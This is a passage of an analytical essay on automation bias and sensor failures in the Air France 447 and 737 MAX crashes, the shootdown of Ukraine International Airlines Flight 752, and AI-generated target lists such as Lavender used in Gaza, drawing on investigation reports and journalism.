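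An airliner measures its speed with a Pitot probe, a forward-facing tube that takes in the oncoming air. A computer calculates the speed from the difference between the pressure in the tube and the pressure of the surrounding air. The A330 has three probes, which feed three separate sets of instruments. Its flight control computers normally use the middle of the three speeds. If one speed differs too much from the others, the computers discard it and average the remaining two. If those two also disagree, the computers reject both and switch to a mode with fewer automatic protections.

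This arrangement works well when a single probe breaks, but the three separate measuring systems were all vulnerable to ice crystals. On Flight 447, the probes flew through the same cloud, and ice crystals entered the tubes faster than the heaters could melt them.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an ordinary defect disables each probe on one flight in 1,000. If the defects are independent, all three probes fail together on one flight in a billion (1/1,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/1,000). But if one flight in 100,000 meets ice that blocks all three, triple failures happen about 10,000 times as often, and a fourth probe of the same design would hardly help.

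Sensors with the same fault can also agree on a wrong reading. The BEA studied 13 other cases in which A330s or similar A340s lost reliable speed readings while cruising. In two of them, the crew switched the autopilot back on when two of the speeds matched, although both were wrong.

### From the autopilot alarm to the stall

At 2:10:05 a.m. (UTC) the autopilot disconnected and an alarm sounded. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the messages on the central warning screen listed the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot, the automatic thrust control and some of the protections, without identifying the cause. One message gave a maximum speed, but none gave a minimum.

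The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took the controls and pulled the nose up to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute. The BEA's simulation indicates that if he had left the stick alone, the aircraft would have rolled gradually but its altitude would have changed little. He may have first pulled back because the display falsely showed a drop of about 300 feet. The A330 uses its measured speed to correct its altitude reading, and the blocked probes had made the measured speed wrong.

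Eleven seconds after the alarm, the other co-pilot said "we've lost the speeds". Neither man called for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, which gives pilots a safe nose angle and engine thrust to use when they cannot trust the speed. The same co-pilot tried to give his colleague better data by connecting the right-hand display to a different source. But the original source was about to recover and the new one was still wrong, so the switch prolonged the false reading.

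On Air France 447, the left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby display for 54 and the right-hand display for at most 61. All three were correct again about a minute after the alarm. By then the aircraft had climbed to about 38,000 feet and slowed to 185 knots, and it was stalling.

### The guidance bars that came back

Each pilot's main display also had a flight director, a pair of crossed green bars that showed how to steer to follow a path set by the computers. The bars disappeared when the speed data became too inconsistent. Unlike the autopilot, which stayed off until a pilot switched it on again, the bars came back by themselves whenever two sources agreed, and they disappeared and returned several times.

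Before the fault, the bars had guided the aircraft to hold cruising altitude. When the bars returned at 2:10:26, the computers had changed to a mode that holds a rate of climb, with a target of 6,000 feet a minute. The aircraft was already climbing at about that rate, so the bars were now guiding the pilot to continue his mistake. From 2:10:47 the bars indicated a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and they stayed on the display for most of the next minute, while the stall warning was sounding. A line of small text showed the new mode, but neither pilot read it out.

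The BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow the bars. The recordings partly support this, because the aircraft's nose stayed close to the horizontal bar, on average slightly above it. However, the investigators had to estimate the position of the bars for part of this period, since the recorder did not store the right-hand speed. Following the bars could plausibly explain why the pilot kept the nose up, but not why he first pulled back on the stick, because he did that before the bars called for a climb.

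### A stall warning that rewarded the wrong action

The stall warning, a synthetic voice calling "stall, stall", sounded briefly soon after the autopilot disconnected. It started again at 2:10:51 and lasted 54 seconds. It was correct, but neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot flying applied full thrust, which is part of the usual response to a stall at low altitude, and kept pulling the nose up.

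The warning then stopped, although the stall was getting worse. To prevent false alarms, the system treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid whenever all three measured speeds were below 60 knots, because the sensors need enough airflow to work. The ice had cleared by this time, but the falling aircraft was meeting the air at such a steep angle that the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots, far lower than the true speed, and the computers switched the warning off.

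When the pilot lowered the nose, as he needed to do, the measured speeds rose above 60 knots, the angle-of-attack readings became valid and the stall warning started again. It stopped when he raised the nose. The warning restarted ten times in the last three minutes, and at least twice he seems to have reacted by pulling up.

This reversal probably did not change the outcome. The BEA considered that by the time the warning first cut out, only an exceptionally determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered. But the reversal did make things harder for the captain, who returned just as the warning stopped. He had almost certainly heard it on his way to the cockpit, but once he was there it kept starting and stopping, which confused his analysis. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

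### What the Air France crew could not see

The computers used the angle of attack to trigger the stall warning, but no display showed the angle to the pilots. A marker on the speed scale normally shows where a stall will begin, but it disappeared when the computers rejected the speed readings. The only specific signs of a stall left were the voice warning and the shaking of the aircraft. It was night, and the aircraft was in cloud. The second co-pilot could not easily see how his colleague was moving his sidestick, because the two pilots' sticks on an A330 do not move together.

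Some of the evidence also suggested the opposite danger, that the plane was flying too fast. When the right-hand probe cleared, its reading jumped up to the true speed, and the arrow on the display that predicts the speed ten seconds ahead showed the jump as acceleration. Pilots could also have read the shaking as a sign of excessive speed, as some training documents taught, but on the A330 it occurs only near a stall. Later, the pilot flying said "I have the impression we have speed" and cut the engines to idle.

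But the crew did have useful data. Their instruments showed a raised nose, high engine power and a descent of about 10,000 feet a minute, which together are strong evidence of a stall. A perfectly careful pilot with time to think would probably have recognised it. These pilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot alarm and the long stall warning, and for 34 of those seconds another alarm was sounding because the plane had left its assigned altitude.

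### One sensor and many warnings on the 737 MAX

Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018 and crashed into the sea about 12 minutes later, killing all 189 people aboard. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by Indonesia's National Transport Safety Committee (KNKT) traces the accident to a sensor that mechanics had fitted the day before.

A 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, one on each side of the nose. Speed and altitude faults had appeared on the captain's display on 26 October. When they recurred, mechanics in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left sensor. The replacement's readings were off by 21 degrees, and the installation test did not reveal the error.

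Several systems used the left sensor, and each reacted to the false angle in its own way.

| What the crew noticed | What it seemed to mean | How the false angle caused it |
|---|---|---|
| The captain's control column shook | A stall was close | The left stall-warning computer relied on the left sensor |
| An "IAS DISAGREE" message | The airspeed measurement was faulty | Computers use the angle of attack to correct the pressure readings behind the airspeed |
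| An "ALT DISAGREE" message | The altitude measurement was faulty | The same correction affects altitude |
| A "FEEL DIFF PRESS" light | The hydraulics were faulty | Near a stall, the aircraft raises hydraulic pressure to make the column harder to pull |
| The nose repeatedly pitched down | The trim, which balances the aircraft, was faulty | Software responded to a stall that was not happening |

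The control column began shaking as the nose wheel left the runway. Nine seconds later the first officer reported the airspeed disagreement, and 28 seconds after that the altitude disagreement. Between those reports he called out a take-off warning and a message about the brakes. The sensor fault was easy to miss because each warning was for a symptom. A pilot who counted the warnings would have thought several systems were failing, although all the signs in the table came from one sensor.

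The first officer then asked the air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude. The captain's display showed 790 feet and the first officer's showed 1,040. The controller replied that the aircraft was at 900 feet. A controller's screen normally shows the altitude that the aircraft's own transponder sends, so the answer was probably another onboard reading, not an independent check that could show which pilot's display was right.

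### The software that pushed the nose down

Boeing added the software in the last row of the table, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), to improve the 737 MAX's handling at high angles of attack. It worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack appeared too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), a summary of the inquiry, identifies the faulty sensor as the only source of data for MCAS.

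The Lion Air crew retracted the flaps about two minutes after take-off, as is routine in a climb. They did not know that this met the last condition for MCAS to activate. MCAS pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain used the trim switches to bring the nose partly back up and asked for the flaps to be extended again, but the aircraft lost about 600 feet. MCAS activated repeatedly during the rest of the flight. The crew started the checklist for disagreeing airspeeds, which was a reasonable response to the message on the display but did not deal with the trim.

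The 737's manuals already had a procedure for a stabiliser that moves without a command. It included two cut-out switches that disconnect the electric trim and would have stopped MCAS. But the checklist described continuous movement, and MCAS moved the stabiliser in bursts. The aircraft flight manual and the crew's training did not mention MCAS, so the crew did not know that it existed, that one faulty sensor could activate it, or that extending the flaps would stop it.

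The evening before, another crew had faced the same fault while flying the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta. They used the cut-out switches and landed safely, though they did not know about MCAS either. They may have been more skilful or luckier. In the technical log, they reported some of the warnings but not the shaking control column or their use of the switches. The cockpit recording from the next morning contains no discussion of the log before take-off.

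### The missing disagreement alert

The aircraft had enough data to detect the fault. Its flight recorder stored both angle-of-attack readings, which differed by about 21 degrees from the take-off run onwards. Boeing had designed an "AOA DISAGREE" message for this situation and intended it to be standard on every 737 MAX, but it did not work on most of the fleet. As Boeing acknowledged in 2019, the display software had linked the message to an optional angle-of-attack gauge, so the message could appear only if the airline had bought the gauge. Boeing's engineers had discovered the mistake in 2017, but the company judged that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in a later software update.

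It is uncertain how much the "AOA DISAGREE" message would have helped the pilots of Flight 610, since it would have been one more warning among many and they would not have learned about MCAS from it. It would probably have been more useful the evening before. KNKT found that the repair for "AOA DISAGREE" was the only task that could have fixed the reported faults. The previous crew never saw the message and so could not report it, which left the mechanics in Jakarta with no prompt to do that repair.

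Even a working alert of this kind can show only that two sensors disagree, not which one is wrong. A third sensor can identify the faulty one, unless the other two have failed together, as the Air France probes did. After the accidents, Boeing changed MCAS so that it acts only if both sensors agree, responds only once to a false angle, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. The first change would have prevented MCAS from acting on Flight 610's faulty sensor. The other two changes would still limit the damage if both sensors gave the same false reading.

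### The dispute over Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302

On 10 March 2019 another 737 MAX crashed shortly after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. Its left sensor had also begun giving a false angle soon after take-off. By then Boeing and the US aviation regulator had told airlines how to stop unwanted trim movements. The pilots used the cut-out switches, but the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the manual trim wheel. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

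The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau blamed MCAS for the crash in its *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022). AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reproduces the bureau's finding, which describes the nose-down inputs as repetitive and uncommanded and the activation of MCAS as "unrecoverable". According to Africanews (2022), the head of the investigation also criticised Boeing for failing to disclose problems with MCAS "early and attentively".

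The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in the inquiry because the aircraft was made in the United States. It agreed that MCAS was part of the cause but disputed that the aircraft was unrecoverable, arguing that the crew could have regained control by managing the speed and trim as existing procedures required. After the Ethiopian bureau left these comments out of the final report, the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. The following month the NTSB (2023) objected to several more findings and repeated that the inquiry had paid too little attention to human performance. The two agencies also disagreed about why the sensor had failed. The Ethiopian bureau blamed electrical faults dating from the aircraft's manufacture, while the NTSB thought that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor.

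Both sides had interests to protect, since Boeing is American and Ethiopian Airlines belongs to the Ethiopian state. France's investigators had less obvious reason to favour Boeing, since its main competitor, Airbus, has its headquarters in France. Yet Flightradar24 notes that they also published separate comments, and Key.Aero reports that they too questioned the findings. John Lauber, a former NTSB member who later worked for Airbus, says in AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* that Ethiopia's report missed important safety lessons by concentrating on Boeing.

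The critics are probably right that the report should have examined the crew's actions more closely, but that does not show that an average crew would have saved the aircraft. According to Kahn and colleagues, the NTSB had itself found that pilots on all three flights with false MCAS activations, including the Lion Air flight that landed safely, reacted differently from what Boeing had assumed in its safety assessment. If none of the three crews reacted as Boeing assumed, that assessment is at least as open to question as the crews' actions.

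According to Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), the Indonesian inquiry listed nine contributing factors rather than a single culprit. It presented Boeing's part as the start of a chain of events that would not have ended in disaster without the other factors. Euronews (2019) groups the factors as design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

### How much of this was automation bias?

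Automation bias explains little of the 737 MAX accidents. MCAS moved the stabiliser itself rather than offering advice that the pilots could accept or reject, and they fought against it. The Lion Air crew mainly lacked knowledge, and heavy workload and poor coordination made this worse. When the captain asked for the emergency steps for unreliable airspeed, for example, the first officer did not respond. Lack of knowledge is a weaker explanation for the Ethiopian accident because the airline had received the new instructions. The crew's handling of the aircraft may have mattered more, particularly the high speed that made the trim wheel so hard to turn.

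Surprise is a good explanation for how the Flight 447 crew reacted in the first few seconds, and the BEA thought that any crew would have been startled. It is a weaker explanation for why they held the nose up for another minute. The co-pilots had never practised manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, so it is hard to tell poor handling from missing knowledge.

If the pilot trusted the returning green bars without checking their mode or his altitude, he made a commission error. The crew may also have made something close to an omission error. Both men noticed that the speeds were wrong, but the second co-pilot then read through the warning screen for help, and the procedure they needed never appeared there. He had learned to use the screen this way, and it would have worked for most other faults.

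The crew's response to the stall warning was the reverse of automation bias. The pilots in the earlier simulator experiments had obeyed a false fire message, but this crew ignored a correct alarm. They may not have heard it properly, since people under a heavy visual workload can fail to notice sounds. Or they may have heard it and thought it was false, as many other crews had done in similar conditions. An A330 in its normal mode does not let a pilot stall it, so a pilot who had not taken in the change of mode had reason to disbelieve the warning. General advice to trust automation less would not have helped this crew, because they needed to trust the alarm while distrusting the bars.

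Like the crew of Flight 447, none of the crews in the 13 other cases applied the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and four did not recognise the problem. The stall warning sounded in nine of these cases. Yet all the aircraft stayed within safe limits, even though one crew had a false speed reading for three minutes and 20 seconds, far longer than on Flight 447. The false data therefore made a mistaken diagnosis likely, but not a crash. Most of the crews held the aircraft steady or descended, which kept them safe without a correct diagnosis.

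### Airbus and Boeing design philosophies

Kahn and colleagues, in a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, use these accidents to compare Airbus and Boeing. Airbus sets "hard" limits, which let the pilot manoeuvre freely only within a range that the computers calculate to be safe. Boeing sets "soft" limits, which warn the pilot and resist an unsafe manoeuvre but still let the pilot go beyond them. Hard limits protect better against human mistakes but leave the pilot less room to overrule a computer that is wrong.

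Kahn and colleagues conclude that neither approach is inherently better and that either works if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to pilots. They suggest that MCAS may have broken Boeing's own principle of basing the design on pilots' past training and experience. For Airbus, they report a concern that strong protection can make pilots dependent on automation and erode the skills they need when it fails.

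It is hard to judge the two philosophies by these accidents, because in each case the aircraft was not behaving as its maker's philosophy would suggest. The A330 lost its hard limit against stalling when its computers rejected the speed data. Boeing treats the pilot as the final authority, but software on the 737 MAX repeatedly worked against the pilots. Dependence on automation may have contributed to the loss of Flight 447, but the crew's lack of high-altitude practice would by itself explain much of their handling. There is better evidence that a change in what the automation does, whether from a fault in flight or a new model, is dangerous if the crew has not learned to expect it. A similar problem apparently led to the F/A-18 shootdown, when an order meant only to ready the Patriot launchers let the automatic system fire.

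### From the cockpit to the weapons console

Weapons crews face almost the same sensor problems. Physically separate equipment can still share a cause of failure, so neighbouring Patriot radars could show the same false missile, much as three probes could ice up together. A weapons display can also turn one bad input into several signs of hostility. If a false track has the wrong speed and course, the software may add a hostile label, a high threat ranking and a predicted impact point, all of them wrong. As on the Lion Air flight, an operator would need to know which sensor each indication came from, but the display rarely shows this.

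The comparison with military engagement is weaker on time pressure. A pilot must keep flying the aircraft while working out what is wrong, but can often hold a steady nose angle and thrust setting that are safe under several explanations. A weapons crew on a ship that may be under attack has no equivalent. The crew can sometimes wait, but waiting is safe only if the target is harmless.

Weapons crews also face opponents who want to deceive them. Unlike the ice in the Air France accident, an opponent can choose to act when a crew is most vulnerable. An opponent can also change tactics to get around the crew's training, while a sensor fault stays the same after pilots learn about it.

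The greatest difference between these cases and military engagement decisions is feedback. An aircraft responds within seconds to what a pilot does, so the pilot can test a mistaken idea about it and abandon it. The Lion Air captain could feel the nose drop and trim it back up, even without knowing why it had dropped. Such feedback can also mislead, as it did on Flight 447, where the stall alarm came back when the pilot responded correctly. But the altimeter kept showing the descent, and the crew could still have responded differently for at least part of the fall.

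A weapons crew can get some feedback before firing. The captain of USS Sides, for example, had a missile radar pointed at Flight 655 and saw that the aircraft did not react. Once a missile is on its way, the crew may have a few seconds to abort it, and the target disappears from the screen in the same way whether it was a bomber or an airliner. The crew of Vincennes fired at what they believed was an F-14, and nothing on their displays at the moment of impact showed that it wasn't.

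## The shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020

On 8 January 2020 an Iranian missile crew shot down a Boeing 737 less than three minutes after it took off from Tehran's international airport, killing all 176 people aboard. By Iran's account, the crew's display showed every direction off by more than 90 degrees, so the airliner seemed to be approaching from Iraq, where Iran expected an American attack to come from.

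About four hours earlier, Iran had fired ballistic missiles at two Iraqi bases used by American and allied troops, in retaliation for the US killing of General Qassem Soleimani. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, had moved mobile air-defence units around Tehran. One of them, a Russian-made Tor-M1, arrived west of the city at about midnight. A Tor-M1 carries its own search radar, tracking radar and short-range missiles, and usually has a crew of three or four.

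Almost everything known about what happened inside that vehicle comes from Iran. The Civil Aviation Organization of the Islamic Republic of Iran published an interim account, *PS752 Accident Investigation Factual Report* (2020), and a final report in March 2021. The fullest examination of the final report is the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (2021), written by a forensic team of civil servants. The team could use classified intelligence but had no access to the operator or the unit's recorders. Canada, which lost 55 citizens, was seeking compensation from Iran.

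### A display turned by 105 degrees

A radar on a vehicle measures direction relative to the vehicle, so the crew has to align the system with north for it to show correct compass bearings. According to the final report, the crew moved the unit 100 metres at 04:54 Tehran time and did not realign it correctly. From then on, every bearing on the display was wrong by 105 degrees. The interim report had put the error at 107 degrees, and the table uses that figure because the interim report also gives the aircraft's true bearing and course.

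| | True | On the display (+107°) |
|---|---|---|
| Bearing of the aircraft from the unit | 143° (southeast) | 250° (west-southwest) |
| Course of the aircraft | 309° (northwest) | 56° (northeast) |
| Course that would lead straight to the unit | 323° | 70° |

The displayed course is 309 + 107 = 416 degrees, or 56 after subtracting 360. The interim report's text gives 52 degrees, but its map gives 56, as Janes pointed out.

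In both columns, the aircraft's course is 14 degrees off a direct line to the unit. The airliner was flying roughly towards the missile crew as it left the airport, and a correctly aligned display would also have shown this. The misalignment changed only the direction it seemed to come from. A correct display would have shown it approaching from the airport, as departing airliners had done all night.

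The error may also have affected where the operator was looking. Air-defence crews often have an assigned sector to watch. If this crew's sector faced Iraq, the misaligned system would have shown it full of traffic from the airport. Experts consulted by the Canadian team thought the operator might then have fixated on those targets and paid less attention to signs that one of them was an airliner. One wrong angle could have made the target's bearing, course and position in the sector all look suspicious, much as a single faulty sensor set off several warnings on the Lion Air flight.

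### Forty-three seconds

According to the final report, the operator detected the target at 06:13:56. At 06:14:19 he tried to report it to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through, and the centre's recordings do not contain it. He fired at 06:14:39, 43 seconds after detection and 20 seconds after the call. The missile exploded near the aircraft 17 seconds later, and he fired a second missile at 06:15:09 because the target was still flying. The interim report's times differ by about two seconds, within its stated margin of three.

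Three days after the shootdown, the Guard's aerospace commander, Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, said that the operator had mistaken the aircraft for a cruise missile and had "10 seconds to decide". The 10-second figure does not match the timeline, unless he meant only the last part of it. But if the operator believed the aircraft was a cruise missile, the time pressure was real. A cruise missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour would cross the Tor-M1's firing range of 12 to 16 kilometres in about a minute. Missile crews also know that an attacker will probably try to destroy them first.

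Hajizadeh added that the air-defence network had reported incoming cruise missiles several times that night and warned all units. The United States did not strike back, so these reports were false as well. An operator who had heard them would have more readily believed that a target was approaching from the southwest.

The interim report states that under Iran's procedure, an operator who could not reach the centre and had received no order to fire was not authorised to fire. This rule protects airliners but risks letting a real missile through when communications fail. The operator could evidently launch without any signal from the centre, so the protection depended on his obeying the rule when he felt most threatened.

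Missile experts told the Canadian team that an operator could probably stop a missile in flight from hitting its target by switching off the radar guidance. This would have given the operator up to 17 more seconds to change his mind after the first launch. Haste is a less likely explanation for the second launch, which came 50 seconds after the unanswered call.

### Where the airliner's identity was known

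From around 04:00, Iran required military clearance for every departure so that its air-defence network could recognise civil flights and avoid attacking them. At about 05:54, some 20 minutes before the missile launch, a military coordination centre cleared Flight 752 to start its engines. The aircraft then followed its planned route, and air traffic controllers received its transponder replies and automatic position broadcasts until the first missile exploded.

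Other parts of Iran's system therefore held the flight's identity, position and course. The published accounts do not establish whether any of this information reached the missile unit. Iran has not explained how the unit, or the centre its operator called, was connected to the centre that cleared the flight. If no data link or working voice channel connected them, the clearance could not have helped the operator.

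The airliner's transponder might not have helped the operator directly either. According to the Government of Canada, Russian IFF equipment can transmit in a different radio band from the one civil transponders use, so an airliner cannot answer it. The team could not establish whether this unit had working IFF equipment or which kind. If the equipment was incompatible with the airliner's transponder, the lack of a reply was not evidence of a threat.

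The Tor-M1 can also carry a television camera. It was still dark, and the camera might have picked up the airliner's flashing lights, although background light near the horizon can interfere. Some countries with older missile systems mark civil air routes on the radar display by hand. That precaution could have made things worse here, because the display would have shown the airliner far outside its marked route.

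The target's height and speed were probably the most useful evidence available to the operator. The misalignment affected neither, and an airliner climbing after take-off should not look much like an incoming cruise missile. But the team did not know how, or how precisely, this unit displayed altitude. Its analysis is also inconsistent about whether a Tor-M1 operator could tell a cruise missile from a large airliner. In one passage, the team writes that a system in good condition, properly used, should allow this; in another, it writes that the system cannot easily do so by itself. If the second is right, the operator needed outside information much more than the first suggests.

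### Canada's doubts about the official account

Fox and Van Themsche (2021), in *Release of Iran's final safety investigation report into the downing of PS752*, gave the Canadian Transportation Safety Board's response. They called Iran's scenario plausible but noted that Iran had provided no evidence for it. Iran's final report did not explain how the misalignment happened, how well trained the operator was or why communication failed. Iran's investigators had treated military activities as outside their remit, a position the board disputed.

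The forensic team accepted that the unit was probably misaligned, but it doubted Iran's explanation that a 100-metre move was the cause. A Tor-M1 would normally drive that distance under its own power, and it would not usually need realigning afterwards. A longer journey on a trailer, with the power off, is a more plausible cause. The team could not confirm that this had happened, but if it had, the unit might have been misaligned since it arrived at about midnight.

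The final report also states that the unit was on standby until 06:07, five minutes before Flight 752 took off. The team found this hard to believe because the unit was on the highest alert, and concluded that it had probably been operating throughout.

Whether anyone could have caught the error depends largely on whether the standby claim is true. Nine airliners left the airport between midnight and Flight 752's departure, four of them after 04:54. If the radar was on, the operator would have seen one aircraft after another appear from the same place in the southwest. Each time he asked his commanders about one, they could have compared his bearing with its real position. The team concluded that the commanders had very likely missed numerous chances to do this. In Iran's version, the previous departure had left 28 minutes before the unit began operating, so Flight 752 was the first one the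 operator saw and there was no pattern to notice.

Iran's version is convenient for the operator's commanders, but the team's version leaves unclear why the unit did not fire on the earlier flights if it was misaligned and watching all that time. Perhaps the operator's calls got through and his commanders identified each flight without noticing that he had its direction wrong. This could have happened, especially if they were overloaded, but they would have had to miss the same error several times. A simpler explanation is that the radar was on standby during those flights. The unit's recorders could probably settle the question, but Iran had not given the team access to them.

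The reason the call failed is also uncertain. Hajizadeh suggested that the network was congested or jammed. Iran's military prosecutor found no solid support for interference, and the Canadian team also thought congestion was more likely than jamming. But congestion should have affected other missile units, and Iran did not report that it had. The team also could not confirm that the operator had tried to call.

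The affected states' larger complaint was that Iran had blamed a few junior soldiers for a danger its leaders had created. The military had rated the risk of misidentifying flights from Tehran as "low", and Iran kept the airspace open without warning airlines that missile units were on high alert near the airport. IranWire reports that Ukraine's foreign minister called the final report "selective" and "deceitful". Rudaw's *Canada says Iran reckless in downing Ukrainian flight* reports that Iran rejected Canada's findings in turn. Iran had also damaged its credibility by denying for three days that a missile had hit the aircraft and by clearing the crash site before foreign investigators could examine it properly.

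### What the courts have added

The legal proceedings have done more to assign responsibility than to explain what the operator saw. In May 2021 a judge of Ontario's Superior Court of Justice ruled, on the balance of probabilities, that the attack was intentional and an act of terrorism. Iran did not defend the case, so the judge heard no opposing argument. A month later the Canadian forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, and thought it unlikely that the operator knew the target was an airliner. The team's finding deserves more weight on the question of intent, because the team had classified intelligence and worked for a government with little reason to excuse Iran.

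An Iranian military court convicted ten members of the armed forces in 2023 and gave the missile unit's commander the longest sentence. The verdict fits the official account but adds little independent support for it, since the court belonged to the state whose forces had fired. That year Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice under a 1971 treaty on attacks against civil aviation. Their case concerns whether Iran met its duties to prevent the shootdown and to investigate and prosecute it properly.

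Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, even if its own forces shot the aircraft down. In 2026, after six and a half years of campaigning, the victims' families announced that Annex 13 would be amended, according to Radio Farda's *پیگیری خانواده‌های جان‌باختگان پرواز ۷۵۲ به اصلاح مقررات هوایی بین‌المللی انجامید*.

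### A wrong bearing and a broken rule

The case for automation bias is weak. In Iran's account, the operator classified the target himself after examining the information on his display, and the software did not label the aircraft hostile or recommend firing. The automated output he accepted was a bearing, which operators normally have no reason to doubt. The Patriot crews in Iraq, by contrast, saw a missile symbol on the screen, and their training encouraged them to believe it.

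The operator could still have made a commission error, a form of automation bias, if his display gave a clear altitude and speed and he ignored them because the direction looked threatening. But nobody has published what his display showed or whether he looked at it. The Canadian team obtained information that he may have been an instructor on the Tor-M1. If so, he is more likely to have known how to read the display, which would make it more important to know what it showed.

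On the official account, the operator had a false bearing, repeated warnings of cruise missiles and no working link to anyone with better data. Even a careful operator might well have mistaken the aircraft for an attacker in those conditions, so the identification may have been reasonable. The launch was unreasonable because Iran's procedure required an order and the operator had none, and fear is a likelier reason for it than trust in the machine.

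That judgement depends on the claim that the operator had no permission to fire, which is also the claim in the account that best protects his superiors. The Canadian team found nothing to contradict it. The team thought that commanders had probably delegated authority to fire to a lower level than usual that night, but that they were very unlikely to have delegated it to the operator himself.

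## AI-generated target lists in Gaza

An Israeli intelligence officer has described spending about 20 seconds on each person on a target list in Gaza before approving a strike on that person's home. The Iranian operator who shot down Flight 752 took longer, though he fired within a minute of detecting it and, by Iran's account, believed a missile was coming. The Israeli officer, who faced no incoming missile, hurried because software had generated so many names and his superiors wanted more.

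Abraham (2024) calls this officer B in *'Lavender'*, an investigation for the Israeli magazine +972 and its sister publication Local Call. The investigation is based on the testimony of six anonymous intelligence officers, including B. All six had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

### Scores for people, proposals for buildings

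Lavender estimates how likely a person is to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, another armed group. According to Abraham's report, the army gave the software data on known members. The software learned what they had in common, then searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100. Officers set a threshold, and anyone who scored above it became a potential target. At its peak, the list held 37,000 names.

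The best public guide to Lavender's inputs is a 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit. The book describes a similar machine but does not name Lavender. Its examples of incriminating features include sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often, all of which innocent people also do, especially in a war.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures as targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists bridges, tunnels and power installations among the targets it evaluates, and The Conversation repeats an earlier +972 finding that it generates targets "almost automatically". Much less is public about its inputs or how officers reviewed its proposals than is public about Lavender, so the evidence about reviewers comes mainly from Lavender.

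Another program, "Where's Daddy?", tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. All three are decision-support systems, like the US military's Maven.

### A voice check in place of a review

In earlier wars, before having someone killed at home, an Israeli officer had to cross-check evidence that the target was a senior militant, find his address and establish when he was there. This was feasible for a few dozen people. After 7 October, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target regardless of rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, most of whom Israel had not been tracking.

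At first, the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked several hundred of its targets by hand and found 90% of them correct. The army then let officers adopt the lists wholesale. Officers were expected to treat Lavender's classification, in effect, as an order. They did not have to find out the reasons for it or look at the raw intelligence.

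For junior suspects, the only remaining identity check was for the officer to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women in their ranks. B. said this meant listening for a male voice, and he did dozens of these checks a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The strike also had to stay within a limit on expected civilian deaths, which two sources put at 15 or 20 for each junior suspect.

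The testimony is stronger on some points than on others. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, but the 20 seconds seems to come from B. alone, although +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributes it to "intelligence officers". The accounts also conflict on how long the practice lasted. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after the first week or two, which is about when the wholesale approval reportedly began. In +972 Magazine's podcast *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide*, Abraham says the minimal checking lasted many months. He also says he wants at least three sources for a claim that rests on testimony alone, which is a good reason to believe the general account but a weaker reason to rely on each number in it.

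### Why a score conceals a stale phone

Suppose a Hamas member uses a phone for two years and then gives it to his brother. The phone's history of calls to other members can still produce a high score. When the phone arrives home at night, the tracking software reports that the target is there. An officer listens to a call and hears a man. The score, the alert and the male voice are dependent inputs, even though they look like three separate reasons to approve the strike. All three come from the phone and would stay the same after the brother received it.

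To catch the mistake, the officer would need to know when someone had last confirmed who was using the phone, or have an older recording of the voice. A score of 85 does not show how old the evidence is or whether it came from the phone's previous owner. The officer might have found the mistake by spending a few minutes on the records behind the score. Abraham's sources say that officers did not have to open those records, but not whether they could.

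B. said that the army often bombed the wrong person at home with his family because a target had given his phone to a son, an older brother or someone unrelated. Other sources described errors involving people who had the same name and nickname as a militant, and police and civil defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. This last error was more likely because the training data, according to a source who worked with the data science team, included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. An officer who saw that a man's calls went mostly to a rescue station might have questioned his score.

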